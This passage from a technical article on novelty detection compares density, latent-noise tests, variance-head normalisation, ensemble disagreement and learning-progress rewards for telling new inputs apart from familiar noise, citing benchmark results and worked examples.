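All three densities are exactly right, but the first detector would flag quiet sounds, the second could not rank sounds, and the third would flag loud ones.

Le Lan and Dinh show that this works in any number of dimensions. For practically any continuous positive score, they construct new coordinates in which the density equals that score, by changing only one coordinate. With two or more dimensions, they can also swap the densities of an ordinary point and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution. Typicality fails as plain density does, because both depend only on *p*(*x*).

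Their example with ordinary pixel values involves no deliberate tampering. Nearly all pixels in an image are shades of black, and a few are white. The black shades spread over a cube of colours with a thousand times the volume of the white cube, so both groups have the same density even though white pixels are about a thousand times rarer. A detector with a perfect density model passes the white pixels and flags one shade of dark grey that a person would hardly notice.

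Likelihood ratios are one solution, because changing coordinates divides both densities by the same determinant and leaves their ratio unchanged. Le Lan and Dinh recommend ratios for this reason, but point out that the background distribution is a guess about what anomalies look like. Thresholding a density alone amounts to guessing that anomalies are uniform in whatever coordinates the data are in. The Mahalanobis distances of a Gaussian fitted to the data stay the same after any invertible linear change, such as converting miles to kilometres, but not after a nonlinear change such as squaring.

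Text is also partly exempt, because a language model assigns probabilities rather than densities to tokens, and relabelling the tokens one-to-one does not change those probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh note that how text is divided into tokens can still matter.

Another reply, from Lily Zhang and colleagues in 2021, is that real failures come from estimation error. They argued that photographs and house numbers do not overlap, so a perfect model of either would give the other a density of zero rather than the high likelihoods seen in practice. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images would make the two distributions overlap. Zhang and colleagues may well be right about house numbers, in which case better models would fix that example. The coordinate argument would still rule out a general guarantee, though it does not show how often density fails in the coordinates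 that engineers use.

### Testing the latent noise

In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) score images with a flow but do not use its likelihood. The flow transforms Gaussian noise into images along continuous paths. They train its network on straight lines between noise samples and reference images to predict the direction from one to the other. To score a new image, they follow the path backwards to a latent vector *z*. If the flow is perfect and the image comes from the reference distribution, the 3,072 entries of *z* should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. A single image therefore gives enough values for a statistical test.

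The first test checks whether the entries have the right distribution. It sorts the *D* entries from smallest to largest and computes the Anderson–Darling statistic, in which Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian:

*A* = −*D* − Σᵢ ((2*i* − 1)/*D*) [ln Φ(*z*₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(*z*₍*D*+1−*i*₎))]

The formula's value averages 1 for true Gaussian draws. At the origin of the 1,000-dimensional example, every Φ is 1/2 and the formula gives *D*(2 ln 2 − 1), or about 386. The origin therefore fails this test by a wide margin, even though it has the highest density.

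Sorting discards the order of the entries, so a second test has to check whether they are independent. Rearranging a typical sample in ascending order would not change its density or its Anderson–Darling statistic, although independent draws would almost never form a smooth ramp. Bomatter and colleagues compute the power spectrum of *z*, which measures how strongly it varies at each frequency, and divide the spectrum's standard deviation by its mean. The result should be about 1 for independent noise and much higher for a ramp or a repeating pattern.

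They convert each statistic to the share of ordinary calibration images that score lower, and take the larger of the two shares as the novelty score. The table compares its AUROC with those of the older methods, all on images of 32 by 32 pixels:

| Reference and anomalous images | Log-likelihood | Typicality | Minus compressed length | *Signal in the Noise* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
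| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.986 |
| SVHN, CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.996 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.910 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

The older corrections look much weaker here than they did in 2019. Subtracting the compressed length helped when CIFAR-10 was the reference set but made detection worse in the other four cases. The choice of compressor explains some of the difference on house numbers. Serrà and colleagues had reached 0.950 with a more efficient format but only 0.787 with PNG, which Bomatter and colleagues used. Typicality still reflects complexity, since the images that scored as most unusual were ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures with plain backgrounds. The comparison does not cover Ren and colleagues' likelihood ratio.

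Small choices in preparing the images can change such results greatly. Bomatter and colleagues describe an earlier test of a diffusion-based detector on CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces. The detector's AUROC was 0.999 when the researchers enlarged the smaller images and 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones. Enlarging had blurred the images, and the detector responded to the blur. In their own study, Bomatter and colleagues shrink the larger images.

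It also tests 19 kinds of artificial damage to CIFAR-10 images. The new method's average AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for the likelihood. It was much better than the likelihood on JPEG compression (0.97 against 0.45) and motion blur (0.90 against 0.26), but its own weakest results were on reduced contrast (0.60) and fog (0.64). On added Gaussian noise, it reached 0.91, while the likelihood was nearly perfect. A score that no longer rises automatically with randomness is less sensitive to noise that really is new.

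The claimed control of false positives comes from calibration. A threshold of 0.99 on the larger of the two shares would flag between 1 and 2% of ordinary images, because either test can trigger it. The researchers therefore add a calibration step and prove that it keeps the rate within the chosen limit. With this step, a poor flow would cause more missed anomalies but no more false alarms. The same kind of calibration would control the false positives of a plain likelihood or a prediction error, so the method's advantage must be that it catches more anomalies at a given false-positive rate. The limit applies to the average over all ordinary images, so if static made up 1% of them, a detector with a 1% limit could flag every frame of static.

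The detector has no matching guarantee of catching anomalies. Le Lan and Dinh's swap of two points leaves a Gaussian exactly Gaussian, so a flow can reproduce the reference distribution perfectly and still map a particular anomaly to an ordinary latent vector. The benchmark results suggest that trained flows seldom do this with entire datasets from other sources, although celebrity faces came fairly close to passing as CIFAR-10 images.

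In principle, the method should work for a robot whose reference data includes static. A perfect flow would turn both familiar static and familiar corridors into Gaussian noise, so the threshold would not have to rise above the entropy of the static, and the fallen pallet might still stand out. In practice, Bomatter and colleagues found that their flow left visible traces of large plain backgrounds in the latent vector. This happened even with some ordinary CIFAR-10 images, which then received some of the highest novelty scores. They suspect the network's architecture is the cause. Their benchmarks add noise only to the anomalous images, so it remains untested whether a flow handles familiar static any better than it handles a plain background.

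## Correcting the score for expected noise

When it rains, spray from the road makes a forecaster's error large, so a large error on a wet road is weak evidence that anything is new. If the forecaster also learned how large its error usually is on wet roads, a detector could compare each new error with that usual size. Nobody has to label inputs as noisy, because the reference data already show where the errors are large.

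### A variance head

The usual design gives the network a second output, called a *variance head*. For each input, the network produces a prediction *x̂* and a variance σ², and it trains on the loss

(*x* − *x̂*)²/σ² + log σ²

Kuhn and Heusinger-Heß derive this loss in *Gaussian Neural Networks* (2026) by assuming that observations follow a Gaussian distribution around the prediction, with variance σ². Raising σ² lowers the first term and raises the second, so a large variance reduces the loss only where errors are large.

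Differentiation gives the best value. Let *E* be the expected squared error on inputs like this one, and write *v* for σ². The expected loss and its derivative are

*L*(*v*) = *E*/*v* + log *v*

*L*′(*v*) = −*E*/*v*² + 1/*v* = (*v* − *E*)/*v*²

The derivative is negative when *v* < *E* and positive when *v* > *E*, so the loss is lowest at *v* = *E*. For example, with *E* = 1, the loss is 1 at *v* = 1, 1.31 at *v* = 1/2 and 1.19 at *v* = 2.

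The best output is therefore the expected squared error, which is the noise variance plus the square of the model's mistake. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation*, derive the same result and conclude that the popular method overestimates aleatoric uncertainty. Kuhn and Heusinger-Heß likewise question the common assumption that a variance head measures noise alone.

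A variance head can also make the prediction worse. The gradient of the loss with respect to *x̂* is −2(*x* − *x̂*)/σ², so the same error produces a gradient 100 times as large where σ² is 0.01 as where it is 1. Training then concentrates on inputs that the network already predicts well. Zhang and colleagues cite two studies that observed this loss of accuracy, and their own method lets engineers train the predictor first and the variance estimate afterwards.

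### Subtracting or dividing

A detector can subtract the predicted variance from the squared error or divide the squared error by it. Both corrections work for the earlier pair of readings, an ordinary noisy one with an expected squared error of 1.00 and a novel quiet one with an expected squared error of 0.26. The table assumes the variance head has learned the correct noise variances, 1 for the noisy reading and 0.01 for the quiet one. Its last two columns also assume Gaussian noise and reference data in which every reading is noisy.

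| Score | Ordinary but noisy | Novel but quiet | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0% |
| Error minus variance | 0 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0% |
| Error divided by variance | 1 | 26 | above 0.99 | 99% |

Subtracting the expected noise puts the average scores in the right order but leaves the spread of the noisy scores unchanged. One noisy reading in a hundred still scores above 5.63, while the novel reading practically never scores above 1. Dividing by the expected noise shrinks both the spread and the average, so a single threshold gives noisy and quiet readings the same false positive rate.

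Division also works when the variance head's outputs are all wrong by the same factor, because engineers set the threshold from the resulting scores. The same error makes subtraction unreliable. If the head predicted half of each variance, the corrected scores would be 0.5 for the noisy reading and 0.255 for the novel one, so the noisy reading would again wrongly score higher.

Dividing by the predicted variance can exaggerate small errors when that variance is very small. Suppose a parked robot's motion sensor is so steady that the head predicts a variance of 0.0001. A tremor of 0.05 from a passing trolley would then score 25, nearly as much as the novel reading in the table. A fixed lower bound on the variance limits this effect. Kuhn and Heusinger-Heß use such a bound in their own networks because a variance near zero would send the loss towards infinity.

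With several measurements, the sum of the squared errors, each divided by its variance, is a squared Mahalanobis distance from the prediction. These variances change with the input, whereas those of a single Gaussian fitted to the reference data are fixed. The robot detector AWARE uses the same principle.

Using the whole training loss, which is a log-likelihood, as the score would bring the original problem back. The logarithm makes noisy readings look less ordinary, as it does in any density score. For example, an ordinary reading has an average loss of 1 if its noise variance is 1, but 1 + log 0.01, or about −3.6, if its noise variance is 0.01.

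### The Aleatoric Mapping Agent

Mavor-Parker and colleagues used subtraction to keep a curious program away from noisy televisions. Their *Aleatoric Mapping Agent* has a forward model with two heads, one for the mean of each value in the next observation and one for the logarithm of its variance. The heads share the layers that extract features. For an observation *s* with *D* values, the agent's curiosity reward is

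*r* = (1/*D*) Σ [(*sⱼ* − *ŝⱼ*)² − *η*σ̂ⱼ²]

The weight *η* sets how much of the predicted variance to subtract. A second setting, *λ*, multiplies the logarithm in the training loss, which changes the variance that minimizes the loss from *E* to *E*/*λ*.

Subtracting the expected noise works better for an agent than for a detector. An agent learns from rewards over many visits, so noise stops attracting it if the rewards from noise average zero, even if single rewards vary widely. A detector often has to judge one input at a time, so the same variation can cause false alarms.

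In the noisy-MNIST test, which pairs each 0 with itself and each 1 with a random other digit, the researchers set *λ* and *η* to 1. The network learned to predict a high variance over most of the image after a 1, and its rewards for the two kinds of pair became equal. The researchers had adjusted the learning rate by hand until the variance estimates looked sensible, which is harder when nobody knows where the noise is.

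They then tested agents in small grid mazes with four or six rooms. One otherwise useless action filled about half of the next observation with random numbers. Without this noise, the agent rewarded for plain prediction error and the Aleatoric Mapping Agent both visited more places than an agent with no curiosity reward. Adding the noise made the plain prediction-error agent explore far less but left the Aleatoric Mapping Agent almost unaffected.

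The results depended partly on the settings. In the mazes, *λ* was 0.1, so a fully trained head would predict ten times the expected error. Subtracting that would make the reward negative on everything familiar, and the researchers replaced negative rewards with zero. In tests on *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, *λ* was 1 and *η* was 2, and the researchers left negative rewards unchanged. A fully learned transition would then have an average reward of −*E*, so the agent would have no reason to seek noise and would be penalised for encountering it.

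In those two games, the distracting action replaced the next frame with photographs. With this distraction, the Aleatoric Mapping Agent outperformed every alternative, including RND, but without it, the agent did worse than both RND and a method that predicts learned features. The researchers suggest that RND remains vulnerable when a trap contains many new states, which is consistent with RND's limited ability to learn static.

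In *Bank Heist*, a test with natural randomness, adding the variance correction to the feature-based method made the car visit more of the maze. Its game score fell, though, because the car no longer kept resetting the banks.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction is not guaranteed to be exact, and that the variance estimate may become unreliable as an agent enters new territory. They believe that some randomness in the agent's choices helped it recover from misleading rewards. The agent did poorly in a later comparison, so these results may depend on the tasks and settings.

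### Edges in chest X-rays

Anomaly detectors for medical images more often divide the error by the expected noise. An autoencoder tends to blur what it reconstructs, which causes large errors along sharp boundaries such as the edges of ribs, even in a healthy patient. *Dual-distribution discrepancy with self-supervised refinement for anomaly detection in medical images* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how Mao and colleagues dealt with these false positives in 2020 using an autoencoder called AE-U. It predicts a variance for every pixel and uses it to normalise the reconstruction error. Because AE-U trains only on normal images, it learns to predict a high variance where normal edges cause large errors.

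Cai, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Dual-Distribution Discrepancy for Anomaly Detection in Chest X-Rays*, compared AE-U with a plain autoencoder on three collections of X-rays. They also combined each with a method of their own. That method trains one group of three autoencoders on normal images and another group on normal images plus unlabelled ones, of which 60% were abnormal. The score at each pixel is the difference between the two groups' average reconstructions. When AE-U supplies the autoencoders, the score is this difference divided by the predicted standard deviation. The table gives AUROCs:

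| X-ray collection | Plain autoencoder | AE-U | Two groups, plain | Two groups, AE-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA | 0.669 | 0.867 | 0.815 | 0.910 |
| VinBigData | 0.559 | 0.738 | 0.710 | 0.859 |
| CXAD | 0.556 | 0.664 | 0.621 | 0.714 |

AE-U improved detection on all three collections, alone and within the two-group method. Division probably accounts for much of the improvement, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the variance head also changes how the autoencoder trains. The researchers shrank every image to 64 by 64 pixels, which would remove some small abnormalities.

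The errors at the edges come mostly from the model's limits rather than from randomness, since a better autoencoder could reproduce a rib's outline. A variance head learns to predict the size of these errors anyway. Zhang and colleagues criticise this bias, but it is useful for novelty detection, because the detector has to compare each error with the usual error in that context, whatever the cause.

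Zhang and colleagues propose a correction that estimates the noise in each training example and forces those estimates to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With plenty of data, this removes the square of the model's average error from the variance estimate, but not the variation in that error. If a model predicted 0.5 too high everywhere, the usual method would overestimate the noise variance by 0.25 and theirs would not. If it predicted 0.5 too high on half of the inputs and 0.5 too low on the rest, both methods would overestimate it by 0.25. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this remaining bias. A perfect version of their estimate would be better for measuring a sensor's noise, but a detector that divided by it would again flag the edges of healthy ribs.

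### Certainty in time series

HypAD, a detector for sensor readings and other time series, lowers the score when the model is uncertain, without using a variance head. *Are we certain it's anomalous?* (Flaborea, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2022) builds it on TadGAN, a detector that reconstructs short stretches of a signal. HypAD maps the original and the reconstruction to points inside a ball with hyperbolic geometry, where distances grow rapidly towards the edge. Training penalises a mistake near the edge much more than the same mistake near the centre, so the network learns to place uncertain reconstructions near the centre. HypAD uses the squared distance from the centre, which lies between 0 and 1, as a measure of certainty. It multiplies this by the reconstruction error and by a second network's score for whether the signal looks real.

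The researchers measured F1, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct. F1 is high only if both are high. Across 11 collections of single signals, from spacecraft readings to web traffic, the average F1 rose from 0.600 for TadGAN to 0.631 for HypAD. HypAD scored lower than TadGAN on five of the 11, including all three synthetic sets from Yahoo.

Some of the gain came from the change of geometry. The researchers therefore also tested the hyperbolic model without the certainty factor:

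| Data | TadGAN | Hyperbolic, no certainty | HypAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single signals | 0.600 | 0.604 | 0.631 |
| Daily activity in retirement homes | 0.323 | 0.397 | 0.428 |
| Water treatment plant | 0.722 | 0.566 | 0.753 |

The certainty factor helped in all three cases. At the water plant, 99.6% of HypAD's alarms were correct, but its recall was only 60.5%, and the best competing method had a much higher F1 of 0.919. The retirement-home results come from only 12 anomalies. On the recording of a resident who had begun to walk more slowly, HypAD marked every reconstruction as certain and had an F1 of 0.364, compared with 0.570 for TadGAN.

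Flaborea and colleagues define a *detectable* anomaly as one where the model is certain and wrong. This definition explains the high precision at the water plant. It may also explain the modest recall, since a real anomaly that makes the model uncertain gets a lower score.

### Surprisal minus entropy

Log-probability scores have an equivalent correction. A token's *surprisal* is −log₂ *q*, where *q* is the probability that the model gave it. Before the token appears, the model's probabilities already imply an average surprisal, which is their entropy *H*, and a variance *V* around that average. For a whole text, the corrected score is

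*z* = Σ (surprisalₜ − *Hₜ*) / √(Σ *Vₜ*)

If the model is calibrated, meaning that each token is drawn from the probabilities *q*, then a token's expected surprisal is Σ *q*(−log₂ *q*), which is the definition of *H*. Each difference in the sum therefore averages zero, whether the next token is nearly certain or completely random. Dividing by the square root gives *z* a standard deviation of about 1, so one threshold can be used for texts of different lengths and degrees of randomness.

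The access keys in the coding assistant's reference data no longer stand out. Each character's surprisal and the model's entropy are both 5.95 bits, so the difference is zero, which is also the average for ordinary prose. The likelihood ratio, by contrast, made familiar keys look less ordinary than prose. For a text made only of such characters, *V* is also zero, so a detector needs a lower bound on the denominator.

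Fast-DetectGPT, which detects machine-written text, uses a statistic of this form with the sign reversed, called *conditional probability curvature*. It flags text that is more probable than expected under the model's own probabilities, whereas a novelty detector would flag text that is less probable than expected.

The correction works less well on the unfamiliar notation from the earlier example, where the model gives each correct character a probability of 1/8. What the model does with the other 7/8 now matters:

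| The model's other predictions | Surprisal | Entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 on each of seven other characters | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 |
| 7/8 on one wrong character | 3 bits | 0.54 bits | 2.46 bits |

The score is high for the notation if the model assigns most of its probability to a different next character. If the model spreads its probability evenly, the notation gets an ordinary score, even though fixed rules determine the next character. This happens because entropy measures how spread out the predictions are, and they can be just as spread out when the model hasn't learned the rules as when the text is random.

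Correcting for expected noise could also hide random text that is new. When someone pastes a password into the children's reading tutor, the first few characters may be very surprising. The language model may then adapt and spread its predictions widely, so the rest of the password lowers the score again.

### How the correction can hide an anomaly

Dividing by the noise variance makes the score less sensitive where noise is expected, even if the variance estimate is perfect. At a false positive rate of 1%, the divided score flags deviations of 0.26 or more where the noise variance is 0.01, but only those of 2.57 or more where it is 1. If the lower variance were for a dry road and the higher for a wet one, a slanted pickup would have to differ from the forecast ten times as much in the rain to be flagged. The correction stops spray from causing all the false alarms, but it cannot recover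 information the spray has hidden.

An imperfect estimate can do more harm. The reference data determine the variance only near the inputs they contain, and the loss puts no constraint on it elsewhere. The novel quiet reading has an expected error of 0.26, and its score depends on what the head happens to output:

| Predicted variance | Divided score |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26 |
| 0.26 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.26 |

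In the second row the reading looks like an average ordinary reading, and in the third it looks more ordinary than most. Kuhn and Heusinger-Heß argue, without measuring it, that inputs far from the training data should lead to high predicted variance. But *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) reports experiments in which estimates of aleatoric uncertainty detected out-of-distribution inputs about as well as estimates of epistemic uncertainty did. An estimate can only detect such inputs if it tends to change on them. If it rises, dividing by it removes part of the signal the detector needs.

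The risk should be smaller for a forward model than for an autoencoder, because a forward model computes its variance from the current observation and action, before the next observation arrives. If a pickup suddenly swings across the lane, the swing cannot affect the variance for that step, though it can affect the variance for later steps. AE-U computes the variance from the image it is scoring, so a tumour that resembles a sharp edge could raise the variance at its own pixels.

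Engineers can test for this before deployment by giving the network artificial anomalies and checking whether the predicted variance rises with the error. They could also raise a separate alarm when the variance is unusually high. That would catch some of the hidden anomalies, but it would also bring back false alarms on ordinary inputs with rare, strong noise.

### Separating the two uncertainties

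A detector that could measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately would avoid most of these problems, because it could ignore aleatoric uncertainty and flag epistemic uncertainty. Several papers since 2024 have examined whether this is possible. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two terms for more than two quantities, which makes their discussions incoherent. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* concludes that the two kinds of uncertainty cannot be separated exactly. It also describes the reverse confusion, in which epistemic estimates predict disagreement among human annotators just as well as aleatoric estimates do.

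Part of the problem lies in the definitions. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves that no classification of uncertainty can satisfy both the standard definition of epistemic uncertainty and the standard measure of it. The definition is whatever uncertainty more training data would remove. The measure is the amount of information that the unknown facts would give about the answer. In the paper's example of a hidden binary fact, the measure classifies all the uncertainty as epistemic, but no amount of training data removes any of it.

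A variance head fails on the same example. All the reference data come from one situation, where outcomes are fair coin flips, so the network learns to predict 1/2 with a variance of 1/4. In a second situation, the hidden fact fixes the outcome at 0 or 1. If the network gives the same outputs there, its squared error is exactly 1/4, and dividing by the predicted variance gives a score of exactly 1. The reference data get the same score, so the detector treats the new situation as ordinary.

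Other researchers have tried to reduce the overlap by changing the model. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) gives the two estimates separate parameters, with prediction error as the training target for one and persistent label ambiguity as the target for the other. This substantially reduced the correlation between them on five benchmarks. But the method needs data that show where labels are ambiguous, such as disagreements between annotators, and a robot's sensor log contains no such data.

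*HybridFlow* (2025) treats correlations closer to zero between the two uncertainty estimates as better separation, and reports that its model usually had lower correlations than networks trained with the variance-head loss. But zero is a questionable target, because the two uncertainties may really rise together. For example, if the noisiest roads are also the least travelled, accurate estimates will be correlated. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) lists possible causes of artificial correlation, including the formulas for the two measures and the tendency of epistemic estimates to vanish as networks grow.

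To measure how much of the correlation is real, researchers need data for which they know both uncertainties. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, 2026) created such data by keeping the inputs of 13 real datasets and generating the answers from known random functions with known noise. They could then calculate the true noise at each input, and the extra error to expect from a model given all the functions that still fit its training data. They tested 17 methods on 312 tasks by comparing each method's ranking of the inputs with the true ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

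The correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. This is mildly encouraging for noise correction, which relies on the aleatoric estimate. But the test inputs came from the same datasets as the training inputs, so these figures are only weak evidence of the estimate's accuracy on new kinds of input. The true noise and the spread of the plausible functions had a correlation of 0.42 with each other. The two estimates from ordinary ensembles of networks were slightly less correlated than that. One method based on decision trees gave two estimates that ranked the inputs identically.

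Wizgall and colleagues also tested novelty detection directly. They fitted the methods to measurements of white wine, then used the epistemic estimates to pick out red wine. Red wine is chemically far from white, and the best methods reached an AUROC of 0.979, while a plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.982. The researchers then compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. The two methods that had ranked epistemic uncertainty best in the main test fell to 0.547 and 0.534, close to chance. A classifier trained on both colours still reached 0.954, so the measurements did contain enough information to tell them apart. An ensemble of networks scored highest of the 17 methods, at 0.666, because its members disagreed more about the red wines.

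## Ensemble disagreement and learning progress

Ensemble disagreement, the signal that worked best on the red wines, can serve as a novelty score on its own. It should be low wherever the ensemble's members have trained on enough data, even if the outcomes are noisy, so the detector does not have to estimate the noise first. Learning progress, the drop in a model's prediction error after an update, should also go to zero on noise, because no update can remove the error that randomness causes.

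### Why models agree about noise

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, rewarded an agent for reaching situations in which five forward models made different predictions. They took the idea from *query by committee*, a 1992 method for choosing which examples are worth labelling. Each forward model starts from different random weights and trains on its own *bootstrap sample*, a random draw with replacement from the recorded data. For an observation *x* and an action *a*, the score is the variance of the five predictions:

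*D*(*x*, *a*) = Varᵢ *fᵢ*(*x*, *a*)

A model trained on squared error moves towards the average outcome, as in the noisy-MNIST test, where that average was a grey blur. Two models that have seen enough outcomes arrive at nearly the same average. Suppose the outcome is one number with noise variance σ², and each model predicts the mean of *n* outcomes of its own. That mean has variance σ²/*n*, so

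expected disagreement = σ²/*n*

expected squared error = σ² + σ²/*n*

With σ² = 1, the two scores soon separate:

| Outcomes per model | Squared error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1.001 | 0.001 |

Disagreement also leaves out errors that all the models make because they are too limited. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm handling keys. The keys obey ordinary physics, but their positions are so hard to predict that an agent rewarded for prediction error might never put them down. Five models with the same limits should converge on nearly the same poor prediction, leaving little disagreement.

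The variance has to be computed from the models' predictions. Pathak and colleagues also tried the variance of the models' errors, which worked significantly worse. If the outcome is 0 and two models predict 1 and −1, their errors are equal in size although their predictions are opposite.

The noisy-MNIST test comes from this paper, although in its version a 0 leads to a different image of a 0. Disagreement fell almost to zero after both 0s and 1s, while the prediction-error reward stayed higher after a 1. In the maze, the disagreement agent learned about as well as a prediction-error agent when the television was absent, and better when it was present. It also did better on Atari games with sticky actions, although it started slightly more slowly in *Pong*.

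Mavor-Parker and colleagues observed the same effect in a simulation with two regions, one where outcomes followed a sine curve and one where they were random draws from a Gaussian. The variance of an ensemble fell over time in both regions. A variance head measures the noise that ensemble variance leaves out, and its estimate fell to zero only on the sine curve, as it should.

### When agreement misleads

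Noise raises disagreement until the models have enough data. Suppose the five models' predictions for a slanted pickup have a variance of 0.05. If wet roads have a noise variance of 1, each model needs more than 20 examples of a wet-road situation before disagreement about it falls below 0.05. On a dry road with a noise variance of 0.01, one example is enough. *URLB* (2021), a benchmark of exploration methods, likewise states that disagreement is low on random outcomes only after thorough exploration. A monitor could therefore raise false alarms in situations that are both noisy and rare in its reference data.

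The calculation also assumes that the models receive the same input many times and that only the outcome varies. If the input itself is random noise, like television static, no frame repeats, and an ensemble has much the same problem as RND.

The opposite failure occurs when the models make the same mistake on something new. Let *v* be the average squared error of one model's prediction, measured from the true mean outcome, and let ρ be the share of it that any two models have in common. The expected disagreement is then

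*v*(1 − ρ)

If ρ were the same for every input, it would only rescale the scores, and adjusting the threshold would correct for that. But ρ may be higher on some novel inputs. An ordinary input with *v* = 0.01 and ρ = 0.2 scores 0.008, while a novel one with *v* = 0.25 and ρ = 0.98 scores 0.005. The models are far more wrong about the novel input, yet they disagree less. Using different starting weights does not prevent this. The five separately trained flows that rated images of house numbers above the kind of photograph they were trained on shared nearly all of that error.

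Adding models to the ensemble makes the disagreement score steadier. For a single Gaussian output, a 1% false positive rate requires a threshold of about 3.3 times the average disagreement with five models, and about 1.8 times with 25. But five full-sized networks need roughly five times the memory and computation of one. Pathak and colleagues tested dropout as a substitute, which needs only one network and gets varied predictions by switching off random units, but an agent using it did not explore as well as one using the ensemble.

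*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) reduces the computation required by training one large world model and adding an ensemble of small networks that each predict its features one step ahead. The small networks add little computation because they train together in parallel. Relying on one world model probably makes shared mistakes more likely. If it compresses an unfamiliar object into the same features as a familiar one, every small network receives the familiar features, so the object's unfamiliarity can't make their predictions disagree.

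Disagreement also does not depend on what actually happens, since its formula contains only the current observation and the action. Pathak and colleagues used this property to train a robot arm's controller directly by gradient descent on the score. The arm then touched objects it had not trained with in about 67% of its interactions, compared with 17% for random actions. A monitor could use the same property to warn before the robot acts. But it would miss the robot whose wheels slip in a familiar corridor, because the models all predict that the robot will move. Detecting the slip requires comparing the prediction with the outcome, for example by dividing the prediction error by its expected variance.

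### From prediction error to information gain

Learning progress does use the outcome. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber says that his first curious programs, from 1990, rewarded prediction error on the optimistic assumption that a predictor will improve wherever its error is high. His 1991 system dropped that assumption by adding a second module to the world model.

This *confidence module* learned to predict how large the world model's error would be. After each observation, the system updated both models and rewarded the controller with the predicted error before the update minus the predicted error after it. Where outcomes are random, the confidence module should come to predict the same large error before and after the update, so the reward averages near zero. Schmidhuber tested the system in a simulated world with 100 states, some of which responded predictably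 and some at random. Its error on the predictable responses fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. The paper does not compare this reward with a reward for prediction error itself, so the experiment is better evidence that choosing where to explore speeds up learning than that the reward resists noise.

In 1995, Schmidhuber and colleagues measured progress as *information gain*, the amount by which an observation changes the program's beliefs. If *p*(θ) is the probability of the model parameters θ before the data *D* arrive, and *p*(θ | *D*) is their probability afterwards, then

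IG = KL(*p*(θ | *D*) ‖ *p*(θ)) = Σ *p*(θ | *D*) log [*p*(θ | *D*)/*p*(θ)]

with an integral in place of the sum when θ is continuous. The coin and the domed metal disc show how this differs from surprise. The first throw of either has a surprisal of 1 bit. For the fair coin, the information gain is zero, because nobody's belief about it changes. For the disc, whose probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, the gain is 0.28 bits. After a thousand throws with 700 heads, another throw still has an average surprisal of 0.88 bits, but its expected information gain is only about 0.0007 bits.

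Calculating information gain exactly requires a probability for every possible setting of the model, which is impractical for large networks. Schmidhuber's 2008 version instead counts how many bits an update saves when a program compresses its past observations. He stresses that the old and new compressors must be tested on the same data. Pathak and colleagues objected in 2019 that researchers had demonstrated learning progress only on low-dimensional inputs, and that it was hard to extend to images.

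### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues presented a version for images, called Learning Progress Monitoring, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The method is for agents that explore, and the "monitoring" in its name refers to a finding that people track their own improvement when they explore. Like the 1991 system, it has two networks. A *dynamics model* *f* predicts the next observation from the current observation *o* and the action *a*. An *error model* *g* takes the same input and predicts how large the dynamics model's error was before its latest update.

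The method measures error as the logarithm of the mean squared error over the observation's values, written here as *ε*. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It chooses an action and observes the result.
2. It computes the current dynamics model's error *ε*, then stores the transition in one memory and the error in a second memory of fixed size, which discards its oldest entries.
3. It computes the reward *r* = *g*(*o*, *a*) − *ε*, or zero if the second memory is not yet full.
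4. It updates its policy for choosing actions, using this reward plus any reward from the task.
5. Every *N* steps, it trains *f* on the stored transitions and *g* on the stored errors.

The reward is the expected log-error before the update minus the actual log-error after it. Suppose an agent opens a door for the first time and the dynamics model predicts the next room badly. If the error model was trained only on easy corridors, it may predict a small error, which makes the reward negative. After the next update, the dynamics model predicts the room better and the error model predicts an error as large as the old one, so the reward for a second visit is positive. Once both networks stop changing, the reward averages zero.

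The reward also averages zero on a random outcome once the networks have settled, but individual rewards vary. For one number with Gaussian noise, the logarithm of the squared error has a standard deviation of about 2.2, whatever the size of the noise. For an image of 3,072 independently noisy values, the standard deviation is only about 0.03.

A simpler design would keep the previous dynamics model and test it and the current model on the same outcome, as Schmidhuber recommends. On familiar noise, the two models make nearly the same prediction, so the difference between their errors would be close to zero every time, not just on average. Hou and colleagues considered this design and rejected it on theoretical grounds.

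### The lower bound

Their main theorem concerns an idealised reward. It assumes that the log-probability of the data under a model with parameters θ is −*c* log MSE(θ) plus a constant, where *c* is positive and MSE is the mean squared error. The reward is

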